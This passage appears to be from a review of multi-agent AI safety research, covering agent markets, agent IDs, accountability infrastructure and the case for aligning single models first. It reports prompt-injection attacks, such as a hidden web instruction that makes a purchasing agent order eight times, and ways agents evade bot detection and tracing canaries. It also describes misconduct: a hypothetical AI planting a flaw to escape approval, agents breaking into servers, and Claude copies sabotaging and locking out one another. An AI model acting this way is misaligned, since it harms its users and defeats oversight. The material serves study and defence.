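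Safety certificates address a different problem, which is that safe agents may cost more to run. Suppose a safe agent costs 11 to run and is worth 13 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 6 and is worth 7. If half the agents are safe and buyers can't tell which, buyers will pay at most 10, the average value of an agent. The safe agents leave the market because 10 doesn't cover their costs. A trustworthy certificate would let them charge up to 13, which would keep them in the market if certification costs less than 2. Tomašev and colleagues admit that people can't always estimate the risks of complex tasks in advance, so a certificate might be wrong.

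The second layer consists mostly of established safety research, some of which is harder to apply in a market. To stop an agent reliably, for example, an overseer must also find and stop all the work that the agent has handed to others. The third layer would monitor the whole market for dangerous patterns, with some warning thresholds kept secret so that agents can't stay just below them. In the fourth layer, courts might treat a group of agents as one legal entity, much as they treat a company, and insurers could charge riskier agents more.

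Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If four independent layers each miss one attack in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past them all, but if they share a weakness, as many as one in ten could. This is a serious concern because the proposal relies on AI for several tasks, including judging contracts, overseeing deposits and monitoring the market. If these overseers run on the same few models as the agents they watch, a single flaw could defeat several layers at once.

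### What simulations have shown

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested simple versions of several market rules in simulations with five to ten agents. Most of the agents followed fixed scripts, such as "honest" or "deceptive". Total welfare was more than 40% lower under strict rules than with no rules, and interactions were no safer. However, the two simulations also had different mixes of agents and different payoffs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules.

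Aiersilan and Savitt also varied how much agents paid for harm to others. A heavy charge cut total welfare from 262 to −67 but left the level of harm unchanged. Their formulas suggest that the scripted agents kept accepting deals that an adaptive agent would have refused. Under the basic settings, a deal with a 60% chance of being beneficial has an expected gain of 0.4 for each of the two agents and an expected harm to others of 0.8. If each agent has to pay for all of that harm, each loses 0.4 on the deal, and the pair pays 1.6 in total, twice what it should. Aiersilan and Savitt found that charging for harm worked better when the system could adapt which deals it accepted, so the bad result is more a reason to set the charge carefully than to abandon it.

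An outside proposal, *Institutional AI* (2026), offers more encouraging evidence for putting rules in the environment. It keeps the rules in a public record outside the agents, logs the agents' actions and has a separate controller punish violations. According to Aiersilan and Savitt, this enforcement reduced collusion substantially more than rules given only in the agents' prompts.

Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures are not yet fully developed. In June 2026, Google DeepMind announced a joint research fund of up to $10 million in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which stated that the tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in the behaviour of large groups of agents did not yet exist. Its priorities included realistic test markets and methods for overseeing agents already in use, so much of the third layer is still a research goal.

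### Delegation and hostile surroundings

Two later papers deal with problems inside such a market. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) examines what happens when an agent gives work to another agent, which may pass it on again. Each transfer also hands over some authority, and it can become unclear who is responsible for the result. If every agent obeys any request that isn't clearly forbidden, a small misunderstanding at the top of the chain can cause harm further down. The researchers want agents to question ambiguous requests and, where necessary, ask a person.

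Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an agent delegate only work whose results somebody can check. If a task is too subjective or too expensive to verify, the agent should split it into smaller tasks until checks such as software tests become possible. This is sensible for code, but some work can't be verified piece by piece. A financial report can make a foolish recommendation even if every figure in it is correct. They accept that subjective tasks will usually need human feedback. They also suggest that short, low-risk tasks skip the process, since negotiating and checking could cost more than the work is worth.

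The other paper, *AI Agent Traps*, is about online content designed to mislead agents. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, it classifies these threats and concludes that developers must treat an agent's whole information environment as a possible source of attack. The proposed defences include training models on hostile examples, filtering what agents read, and giving online sources verifiable reputations. The researchers also note that the law doesn't yet settle whether the agent's operator, the model's provider or the website's owner should be liable when a compromised agent commits a crime. Many of the threats have no standard test, so it is hard to know how well agents already in use would resist them.

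### Bargaining instead of central control

Séb Krier, a co-author of *Distributional AGI Safety*, leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which Krier wrote in a personal capacity, makes a political case for leaving much of this coordination to agents. It starts with harms that people impose on others without compensating them, such as traffic fumes. Governments usually respond with general rules because officials can't know how much each person minds. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy enough, the people affected could make their own deals. It rarely is, since the residents of a street can't negotiate with every passing driver, but Krier thinks their agents could.

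Suppose a shortcut through a street saves a delivery company $3. If the residents would accept the fumes for $2, both sides gain by agreeing on a price between $2 and $3. If a child with asthma lives there and the residents want $8, the truck takes another route. A ban would prevent the deal in the first case, and free access would cause needless harm in the second. Krier adds that agents could waive the price for a neighbour on the way to hospital.

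Krier fears that governments will treat AGI like a weapon and centralise control of it, repeating the mistakes of economic planning. In Krier's scheme, the state would still define rights, enforce contracts and forbid actions too dangerous to put a price on, such as releasing a pathogen. Within those limits, people would choose among competing agents, and Krier expects those that serve their users badly to lose customers. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, similarly envisages agents faithfully representing people in cheap negotiations.

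Competition between agent providers may well produce loyal agents, at least where users can tell when an agent serves them badly. But agents loyal to sellers can still keep prices high for customers, as in the earlier example of the two sellers. Competition between providers won't protect those customers, so Krier's answer has to rely on the state and on customers' own agents.

### Unequal agents and failed bargains

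Easier bargaining also doesn't settle who should pay whom. If the residents have a right to clean air, the truck company must pay them, but if the company has a right to use the street, the residents must pay it to stay away. Poor residents may also accept $2 because they need the money, even if the fumes harm them as much as anyone. Krier accepts both points and leaves the initial rights to law and democratic politics. Everyone would have an equal vote on some community decisions, and public vouchers could pay for basic agents.

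Krier also expects the technology to become cheap, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison is weak because phones don't negotiate against one another. An agent that is excellent by today's standards could still lose to a slightly better one. Vouchers would keep people from going without an agent, but bargaining would be equal only if people had similar agents or rules limited the advantage of a better one.

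Hold-outs are another problem. Suppose a developer needs the consent of three homeowners, whose true minimum prices are $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000. Krier suggests that each owner privately enter a minimum and that software turn these into a single offer that pays every owner the same amount. Krier claims that honesty would then be the best strategy, but if the payment has to satisfy all three owners, the third owner's stated minimum sets it. By claiming $40,000, that owner gains an extra $10,000 if the developer is willing to pay $120,000 in total. If the developer will pay only $100,000, the exaggeration prevents a deal that honest answers would have allowed.

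Krier's second safeguard is a recurring tax on the price each owner claims. The tax discourages exaggeration, but it also penalises an owner who truly can't bear to leave. The wider problem, as in the bicycle sale, is that each side may still gain by hiding what it would accept, even if agents can make it much easier to exchange offers.

Markets can also fail before any bargaining begins. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, point out that choosing an agent is a strategic decision, because its performance depends on which agents others choose. Two sellers choosing between aggressive and restrained agents could therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for mediating these choices to benefit society. Mediation did well in the *CoopEval* experiments, but in a real market a mediator that served only the sellers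 could help them fix prices.

Who controls the agents also matters. The economists' study *The Coasean Singularity* stresses the difference between agents that work within one platform and agents that work across several. A shopping agent confined to a single marketplace can't take its user's business elsewhere, so it has less bargaining power there.

Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a planned experiment that may provide some evidence. In the experiment, partly inspired by Krier's essay, agents will introduce attendees to one another, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. The low stakes make it a reasonable place to start, but they also give attendees little reason to hold out or deceive each other. A harder test would randomly give some participants better agents, have everyone bargain over real money, and record how much those with weaker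 agents lost.

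## Governance institutes' work on making agents identifiable and accountable

Researchers at several governance institutes are trying to work out how to tell which agent acted dishonestly and who owns it. Google DeepMind's plans for agent markets assume this is possible, because a market can't otherwise confiscate a dishonest agent's deposit. The researchers argue that, whatever agents are like inside, the people they harm need to know which agent acted, for whom, and how to stop it or undo what it did.

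Alan Chan, a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has led much of this work. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a talk to alignment researchers, Chan argued that alignment changes the agent and will inevitably have limits, so people should also change the environment in which agents act.

### The papers of 2024 and 2025

This work began with *Visibility into AI Agents* by Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), which proposed three sources of information about agents already in use. Identifiers would let outsiders recognise that they are dealing with an agent and which one it is. Real-time monitoring would let the company that runs an agent notice trouble and intervene. Activity logs would keep a record for later investigation.

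These measures are meant to reveal things that a safety test before release can't, such as which tools users will later connect to an agent. They could also expose harms that are hard to see in a single company. For example, a hiring agent's slight bias might be obvious only to someone who compared many companies. An overseer may also have to stop an agent's subagents, but Chan, Ezell and colleagues knew of no method for telling when an agent had created one.

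In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who co-wrote the visibility paper, compares AI agents with people who act on behalf of others. The law already has ways to hold such people accountable without watching them constantly. Shareholders, for instance, can read a company's audited accounts and sometimes dismiss its directors. An AI agent may be easier to supervise than an employee in one respect, because software can record everything it does. But AI agents act too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring, and their inner workings remain opaque. Kolt thinks developers and regulators should make visibility a priority, because without it consumers are unlikely to trust agents with anything important.

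Later in 2024, Chan, Kolt and colleagues set out in *IDs for AI Systems* what an agent's ID should contain. An aircraft's tail number identifies a single plane and lets an inspector find its maintenance record. An agent ID would likewise identify one running copy of an agent rather than the model behind it, since two copies can behave very differently if, for example, an attacker has hijacked one. Besides the identifier, the ID could include the name of the company running the agent, safety test results, past incidents and a link to any agent that created it, which an investigator could use to trace a subagent back to its source.

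An agent's ID is useful only if others can rely on it. Ordinary web encryption stops attackers from altering an ID in transit, and a digital signature stops them from forging one in a reputable company's name. To stop someone from attaching a genuine ID to a different agent, the issuer must also bind the ID to whatever the agent sends, as existing standards do for claims about where an image came from. Even with these cryptographic protections, the recipient still has to trust the issuer.

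Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommended only limited trials of agent IDs, mainly where agents handle money or contact people. They thought services should still admit agents without IDs, but perhaps limit how quickly those agents can act.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes IDs in a much larger scheme with three functions and nine kinds of tool. The paper compares the scheme to road safety, where driving lessons improve the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras improve the road.

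| Function | Tool | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Link an agent to a person or company that answers for it |
| Attribution | Certification | Let others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Identify a running agent and point to its certificates |
| Shaping interactions | Agent channels | Separate agents' traffic from people's, so that a service can close one and keep the other open |
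| Shaping interactions | Oversight layers | Flag risky actions and let a person or a trusted program reject them |
| Shaping interactions | Communication between agents | Provide common addresses and rules for messages |
| Shaping interactions | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements, for example by holding money in escrow |
| Detecting and remedying harm | Incident reporting | Collect and act on reports of harm or near misses |
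| Detecting and remedying harm | Rollbacks | Cancel or undo what an agent did |

Some of these tools are much easier to introduce than others. A company that adds an oversight layer to its own agents benefits immediately, even if nobody else has one, but an ID is useless until other people's systems recognise it. Unfortunately, agents with different owners need IDs and common rules most.

In April 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) surveyed the wider field in *AI Agent Governance*, which sorts measures by whether they align agents, control them, make them visible, secure them or fit them into society. It lists IDs and logs under visibility, and rollbacks and shutdown under control. A shutdown may need to be gradual, because abruptly stopping one agent in a connected system could make others fail. The survey also cites the foundation's driving experiment, but wrongly describes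 the blocked ambulances as crashes. It concludes that few researchers work on these questions and that most of the measures are theoretical. Chan has since published papers on analysing incidents and on permission manifests for agents that use the web.

### Eight orders of flour

Suppose a bakery's agent buys flour from a wholesaler's agent. The baker wants 20 sacks, which cost £400, and lets the agent spend up to £500 per order.

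When the bakery's agent starts up, the company that runs it issues an ID. The wholesaler's agent checks the signature on each message against a key that the company has published. Only part of this system exists. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests at the end of 2025. This signature shows that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not that it came from this bakery. A login identifies the bakery's account with the wholesaler, but it doesn't connect the agent's activity there with its activity elsewhere or with the work of its subagents. There is still no ID that every business an agent deals with can be expected to recognise.

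The wholesaler also wants proof that the bakery's agent is allowed to spend the money. *Governing Agentic AI* points out that an agent usually logs in as its user and gets all of the user's permissions. The wholesaler therefore sees a valid login but cannot tell that the baker set a £500 limit. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), organisations can increasingly describe what their own agents are capable of, but even they often have no consistent way to determine what an agent may do in a particular job. The Forum proposes a written authorisation record for each deployment. The wholesaler's agent could check the baker's limit only if both companies used the same format for these records.

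Before sending card details to a wholesaler's agent, a bakery's agent might check for a certificate that the wholesaler's agent deletes them after use. Existing website certificates verify who owns the web address, not how the owner behaves. Staufer and colleagues found documented testing by outsiders for only 3 of the 30 agents they examined. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that some properties may be impossible to certify, such as whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

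They also describe the failure of TRUSTe, a certification scheme that sold privacy seals to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often made no checks. One study found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, presumably because dubious sites had the most to gain from buying one. If agents were certified, another body would need to inspect the issuer of the certificates.

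Suppose the bakery's agent, while comparing prices, reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to place every order eight times. The agent spends £3,200 instead of £400. Each order is genuine, correctly signed and within the £500 limit, so all eight pass the identity and authority checks. An oversight layer could have asked the baker to approve the second identical order, but if it asked about every order, the baker might soon approve them without looking.

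The logs should show what happened, but each company holds only part of the record. The bakery's agent logged the page with the hidden instruction, and the wholesaler logged eight valid orders. An investigator needs both logs, and could match them easily if the same ID appeared in each. Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents show users a detailed trace of their actions and reasoning, while 12 provide no usage monitoring or only warn users who reach their usage limit.

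The baker then reports the incident, which could protect other bakeries because the hidden instruction will work on any similar agent that reads the page. Some AI companies pay people who find security flaws, and several civil-society groups keep databases of AI incidents. But in 2025, Chan, Wei and colleagues found that no mechanism committed governments or companies to respond to the incidents in those databases. The existing systems also took reports only from people, although the wholesaler's agent was best placed to notice the eight identical orders. If agents could file reports, the systems' operators would need to filter out many spurious ones, including some from attackers trying to distract investigators. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still described the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

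Finally, the baker wants to cancel seven orders and recover £2,800. This step relies on the oldest rules and practices, because banks can void fraudulent payments and American law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit-card charges. It is less clear that these cover an order that the baker's own agent placed, within its limit, on a stranger's instructions. A refund also won't recover flour that is already on a lorry. The two companies could have agreed beforehand to reverse any sale if an independent monitor found that someone had hijacked one of the agents. But if reversals were free, the baker would have less reason to supervise the agent, and its developer less reason to make it secure. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest treating reversals like insurance, with the user paying premiums and a share of each loss.

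Even if every part of this system worked, someone would still have to write liability rules to determine whether the baker, the wholesaler or the agent's developer should bear the loss. Chan, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the tools can only establish who was involved.

### What developers disclose

The AI Agent Index records what the public can learn about agents on the market. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that developers wrote plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety. The following year, Staufer and colleagues covered fewer agents in greater depth, with 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and developers had published nothing on 135 of the resulting 240 safety items.

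Agents that businesses use to automate their work had the most safety information missing, at 66%, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for those built into chat products. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with some information on all eight points.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented default practice of disclosing that the agent is an AI | 21 |
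| Published details that let websites recognise the agent | 7 |
| Web traffic made to look like an ordinary person's browser | 6 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Able to act unattended, with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| Published safety evaluation of the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| No published results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |

These numbers measure disclosure, and safety only indirectly. Staufer and colleagues read public documents and did not test the agents, so a missing entry may mean a safeguard exists but nobody has described it publicly. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. The two editions used different criteria, so comparing them can't show whether disclosure has improved.

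One dispute in the Index suggests that some developers have a reason not to identify their agents. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that automated visitors should not access. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works "just like a human assistant" and needn't obey the file. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Another developer, Browser Use, advertises that its agent gets past systems meant to block automated visitors.

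Perplexity is right that a shop doesn't normally ask customers whether they are buying for someone else. But a human assistant can't visit a thousand shops at once, and a shop that mistakes an agent for a person can't take precautions against hidden instructions or repeated orders. The dispute also shows that agent IDs are unlikely to spread just because websites find them useful. Developers will avoid IDs if websites use them mainly to shut agents out, so websites would have to offer something in return, such as faster access or exemption from the puzzles that test whether a visitor is human.

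### Contracts without an intermediary

Most of GovAI's proposals rely on an intermediary, such as a company that issues IDs, an auditor or a bank. The British research funder ARIA wants agents to be able to make contracts securely without one. In the thesis for ARIA's *Scaling Trust* programme (2026), Obadia and Greco worry that two people's agents will otherwise have to meet on a shared platform that sets the rules and fees and can see everything they do.

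Obadia and Greco use "contract" to mean any agreement whose terms software can check or enforce. For example, a borrower might show a lender years of financial records on condition that the lender deletes them after making a decision. Today the borrower has to trust that the lender has deleted them. Obadia and Greco want the lender's system to supply a proof of deletion that the borrower's agent can verify.

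Obadia and Greco expect to rely on two technologies. Programmable cryptography lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, or prove that it ran a program correctly without revealing the data, but it is still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware does similar work inside a protected part of a chip, and is practical now but offers weaker guarantees. They would therefore start with secure hardware where little money is at stake, and use cryptography for more valuable deals where the delay and expense are acceptable.

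An agent in this scheme finds out what its user will allow, negotiates terms with the other agent, chooses or designs a way to carry them out securely, and reports back in a form the user can check. ARIA is funding open-source tools for these tasks, mostly for negotiation and secure design, as well as basic research. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes one early project, which studied how agents that don't trust each other can negotiate and enforce contracts.

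The programme also has a testing ground called the Arena, where agents score points for completing a task and for following their security rules, such as not leaking private data. Some teams enter solely to make other agents break their rules. ARIA's programme page describes a physical site in Britain where agents will run small businesses, operate machines and sell real products. If the Arena works as planned, it will provide evidence that the papers on agent infrastructure mostly lack, because people will try to defeat the safeguards and agents will sell real goods.

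Obadia and Greco believe they can make progress on coordination even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is plausible in the borrower's case, since a sound proof of deletion holds whatever goals the lender's agent has. It is less plausible in the baker's case, because cryptography can prove that an agent agreed to something but not that its principal wanted it. All eight flour orders were genuine, so a self-enforcing contract would have enforced the mistake each time.

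Physical goods are another difficulty, because a contract that runs on computers needs a reliable report of whether a delivery arrived. ARIA is funding research on this too, including how an agent could verify that a sensor reading is authentic.

Private contracts may also conflict with accountability, because an investigator can't examine a deal that outsiders can't see. Obadia and Greco list hidden messages among the new abilities that agents could bring to secure interactions, but they also warn that agents that learn cryptography might collude against people. Cryptography could also partly help investigators, because an agent could prove that an order was within its authorised limit without revealing the limit or anything else about the bakery. This works for rules written down in advance, but it wouldn't help an investigator looking for misconduct that nobody had thought to forbid.

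### Who could misuse the records

An ID system that can trace agents' harmful purchases can also trace harmless ones, and Chan, Wei and colleagues accept that this loss of anonymity could endanger people, hinder whistleblowers and discourage new ideas. IDs could also help criminals if an agent's log leaked. Attackers could learn whether the agent handled large sums and which websites it often visited, and could then hide instructions on those sites.

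Their main reply is that an agent's owner can be traceable without being known to everyone. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only for good reason, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Alternatively, the ID could reveal only that a real person is responsible. This protects the baker from a nosy wholesaler, but the intermediary would still hold a valuable list of who owns which agents. And once it had disclosed a name, it could do little to stop the recipient from passing it on.

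*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, discusses giving more groups, including governments in the Global South, a say in what companies log and who can search the logs. Shared control would make it harder for a few cloud companies to abuse the records, but each additional reader could also leak them. The surest protection is to collect less data. Chan, Kolt and colleagues took this approach when they suggested attaching a user's identity to an ID only where the stakes are high.

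### Agents without IDs

People who mean harm will try to avoid giving their agents IDs. Investigators eventually traced the agents in the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI, but AI Frontiers warns that the next attack may be harder to trace. A malicious operator could hide their tracks, or an agent with no human principal might try to run itself on poorly monitored computers. If nobody can trace an agent, its victims have no recourse.

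IDs can still help if most honest agents carry them, because a missing ID then becomes a warning sign. Web browsers similarly flag sites that don't use encryption. Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* suggests that online platforms could block agents that don't identify themselves properly. A scammer would then have to steal an ID, find a careless platform or pretend to be a person. The last is the most worrying, since some commercial agents already blend in with human traffic and the usual tests for telling people from machines are unreliable. Platforms could require people to prove they are human, but that would extend the privacy problem to everyone.

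Another reply is to trace agents without registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes planting a distinctive piece of text, called a canary, where a suspect agent will read it. The company that hosts the agent can then search its records for the canary and find the account responsible. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. An attacker might filter out odd strings of characters, so the researchers also made canaries that depend on meaning and survive paraphrasing. To remove these, an attacker has to delete or corrupt so much text that the agent gets worse at its task.

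This could work well for agents that run on a company's servers, provided the company keeps records and is willing to search them. It wouldn't work for an agent running on a criminal's own computer, because there is no vendor to ask. For such agents, Chan, Wei and colleagues hope to rely on reports from whoever deals with them.

Tracing an agent to its owner happens only after the damage is done. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for cyber-espionage. In *The Infrastructure Gap*, Saade and Kang (2025) argue that safeguards on the AI company's platform can't prevent such attacks by themselves, and that agents and the systems they approach need a shared way to establish identity and trust. The practical lesson for ordinary companies is to give an unidentified agent very little access, even if they could trace its owner later.

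### Copied and modified agents

A genuine ID may belong to an agent that has changed since it was certified. Somebody could certify an agent, retrain it and keep showing the old certificate. Auditing the company that made the agent won't prevent this if large numbers of users modify and run their own versions. Certificates can also become outdated without any deliberate change, because an agent accumulates memories and may come across hidden instructions. Issuers could limit how long a certificate lasts and revoke it when the agent changes, but to revoke it they would have to detect the change. That may require reading the agent's logs, which raises the privacy problem again.

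Identity binding works much better when an agent is modified. A wholesaler that knows which bakery sent an agent can complain to the bakery, however much the agent has changed since its last inspection. Theft of the secret key behind the agent's ID is a more serious problem. If somebody copies the key, the bakery may be blamed for orders it never placed, so it needs a way to cancel the ID quickly.

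### Old systems or new ones

Shared systems are hard to replace once everybody depends on them. The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol to share which destinations they can reach, but the protocol doesn't verify this information. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took the site down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a version of the protocol that verifies the information.

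An agent's good reputation might be hard to move between platforms, just as a restaurant can't move its Yelp profile to Google. Companies may benefit from keeping their systems incompatible. Of the 30 agents in the Index, 20 already support the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and six support a protocol for communication between agents.

Chan, Wei and colleagues warned in early 2025 that separate channels for agents would be easiest to introduce while agents still struggled with websites built for people. Browser agents can now use such sites by clicking and typing, so developers have less reason to want a separate channel. It therefore seems better to start early than to wait for a perfect design, beginning with procedures for updating the system and with tools such as oversight layers and rollbacks, which one company can replace without persuading everyone else.

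The researchers also differ on how much needs to be new. Chan, Wei and colleagues mostly look for ways to extend login systems, website certificates and bank refunds. Chan thinks private companies are well placed to provide most of the infrastructure, but sees some important roles for governments. The dispute over robots.txt shows that old systems don't always fit, since website owners wrote those files for programs that collect pages in bulk, not for agents that shop. ARIA is more interested in inventing new security methods, though it also plans to reuse existing tools and pay to improve them.

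The choice probably depends on whether a trustworthy institution already does the job. For the baker, a card payment that a bank can reverse is safer than an irreversible automatic contract. ARIA's new methods would be much more useful to the borrower, because no institution today can confirm that a lender has deleted every copy of a file.

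## The case for making each model safe first

Many AI safety researchers would put most of the effort into making each model reliably safe, and leave interactions between models for later or for others. They can accept that agents will sometimes fix prices or sabotage each other, and still think that a badly behaved model is the greater danger and that fixing individual models would make the other problems much easier to solve.

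### Why start with the individual model

Much of what can go wrong in a group depends on its members. If 50 agents work on a project and each has a 1% chance of doing something seriously dishonest, the chance that at least one does so is about 40%. If better training cuts each agent's chance to 0.1%, the group's chance falls to about 5%. The improvement is even greater when one agent checks another and harm gets through only if both cheat. The same training then cuts the risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million. These figures hold only if agents fail independently, which copies of one model often don't, but a developer who fixes a model also fixes every copy of it.

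Honesty could even solve some bargaining problems. In the earlier bicycle sale, a buyer who can pay only 40 has no believable way to say so. If everyone knew that the buyer's agent never lies, it could state the limit and the sale would go through. But a buyer who could pay 100 would prefer an agent willing to claim a limit of 40, so this works only if developers refuse to sell agents that will lie.

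A single misaligned model may also be dangerous on its own. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out how Google DeepMind hopes to avoid severe harm from AGI. They imagine an AI that is rewarded whenever people deploy the code it writes, so it learns to get code deployed rather than to write good code. Once its developers trust it with more permissions, it plants a flaw that lets it deploy code without their approval. This is a case of deceptive alignment, in which a model knowingly pursues a goal its developers don't share and works to escape their control. This risk worries Shah and colleagues most, although they had not yet seen training produce an unintended long-term goal of this kind.

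Most remedies for multi-agent risk also depend on trustworthy models. In Google DeepMind's proposed agent market, for example, deposits would not protect anyone if the AI overseers lied.

Commercial incentives and existing institutions may deal with many of the remaining problems. A company whose purchasing agent keeps getting into disputes with suppliers' agents will switch to a better one. Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and competition authorities punish cartels. But customers push developers to fix only the failures that hurt the customers themselves, so sellers won't complain about agents that keep prices high.

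Finally, capable and honest AI could do much of the remaining research. Shah and colleagues expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking that AI safety requires. Such systems might work out bargaining methods and security protocols far faster than the few people now working on them, and DiGiovanni's plans for research on safe Pareto improvements partly rely on the same hope. That help would come too late if agents did irreversible damage first. AI systems doing this research will also probably work in large teams, so failures between agents could undermine the research meant to prevent them.

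Obedience is harder to defend than honesty in this argument, because an obedient model will also obey people with terrible aims. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) agree that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely and that good governance seems essential to prevent such misuse.

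### Critch and Shah in 2020

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote one of the 2020 agendas, published a ranking of research areas later that year. Critch scored each area out of ten for how much it would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something as bad.

| Research area | Score | Critch's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning people's preferences; robustness in unfamiliar situations | 1 | Companies already have strong incentives to do this |
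| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | It may mostly help people deploy fleets of agents |
| Theory of idealised agents | 3 | Anyone could use the results, for good or ill |
| Avoiding side effects | 4 | It could limit harm to outsiders |
| Fairness; interaction between people and robots | 6 | It makes researchers think about society and real people |
| Computational social choice (group decisions by algorithm) | 7 | Governance may need automating when events move too fast for people |
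| Accountability; interpretability | 8 | Outsiders could hold companies to account, and rivals could cooperate more easily |

Critch argued that aligning AI with a person or institution is not enough to prevent extinction, because safety also depends on interactions among many people and many systems. Critch wanted researchers to anticipate what society would demand of AI and to show that companies could meet those demands, so that they would be easier to turn into law or professional standards.

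Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 paper, disagreed with the order. Shah had estimated about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that doesn't try to do what people want, assuming no extra work by people worried about the long-term future. Shah put the chance no higher because companies have strong reasons to avoid such failures. Shah therefore thought the two might agree about commercial incentives and disagree mainly about governance, where Shah was much more optimistic that society would cope by default.

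A 10% chance of catastrophe is ample reason to work on alignment. Whether alignment should come first depends on the size of the risk from poor governance and on how much an extra researcher could reduce either risk. Neither Critch nor Shah had measurements of these. They also disagreed less in practice than it seems. Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, a central technique of cooperative AI, only 2 out of 10. One of Critch's two favourites was interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. Interpretability is mostly research on single models and is a large part of Google DeepMind's plan.

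### Google DeepMind's division of risks

Shah and colleagues divide the dangers of AI into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately gets an AI to cause harm. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm its developer didn't intend. In a mistake, the AI doesn't know that its output will be harmful. Structural risks come from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems, where no change to just one of them would have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues place most of the failures that concerned Critch and Krueger in this last area.

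The paper then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, should make severe ones unlikely. They leave out structural risks because they consider these a much bigger category, in which each risk often needs its own solution, and because they think AI developers are badly placed to create the norms and institutions required.

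Making each model safe first is better read as a division of labour than as a claim that multi-agent risks matter less. A developer can in principle detect misalignment by examining the model, but can assess a structural risk only by looking at the world the model operates in. Shah and colleagues also favour measures that a company can quickly add to its existing training process, because they think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030. They expect some benefit for structural risks too, because a government can more easily regulate models if developers know how to make models follow a chosen standard.

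Their definition nonetheless leaves a gap. Later in the paper, they write that structural risks develop slowly enough to leave plenty of time to counteract them. That fits their examples, such as people gradually handing political decisions to AI, but not the flash crash, which took minutes. None of their examples involves agents bargaining or colluding. A fast cascade among many agents doesn't fit well in their "mistakes" category either, since each agent's output may be harmless in isolation. The most distinctive multi-agent failures could therefore go unexamined because each research team assumes another team is responsible for them.

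Some Google DeepMind researchers have worked on both individual-model and multi-agent safety. Allan Dafoe, who led the 2020 cooperative AI agenda, co-wrote the April 2025 paper. So did Séb Krier, who warned with Tomašev and other colleagues later that year that focusing on individual models could miss a patchwork AGI. The company later announced its joint fund for multi-agent research, so it now pays for some of the work that the April paper set aside.

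### Claude agents with conflicting instructions

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly treat interactions between agents as part of testing and securing their own models. OpenAI's researchers discussed the subject at a security conference in August 2026, after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers. According to Anderson, the researchers believe that training models to work as subagents helped make them defer to other agents.

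Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the team that looks for dangerous behaviour in the company's models, describes experiments designed for the purpose. In one, three copies of the same Claude model worked on a single piece of software. Each had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language and didn't know at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

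With every model, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. In many runs, one agent won by locking the others out. In other runs, all but one gave up, or the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions and agreed a truce. Some agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a person to decide. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had locked the others out before relenting.

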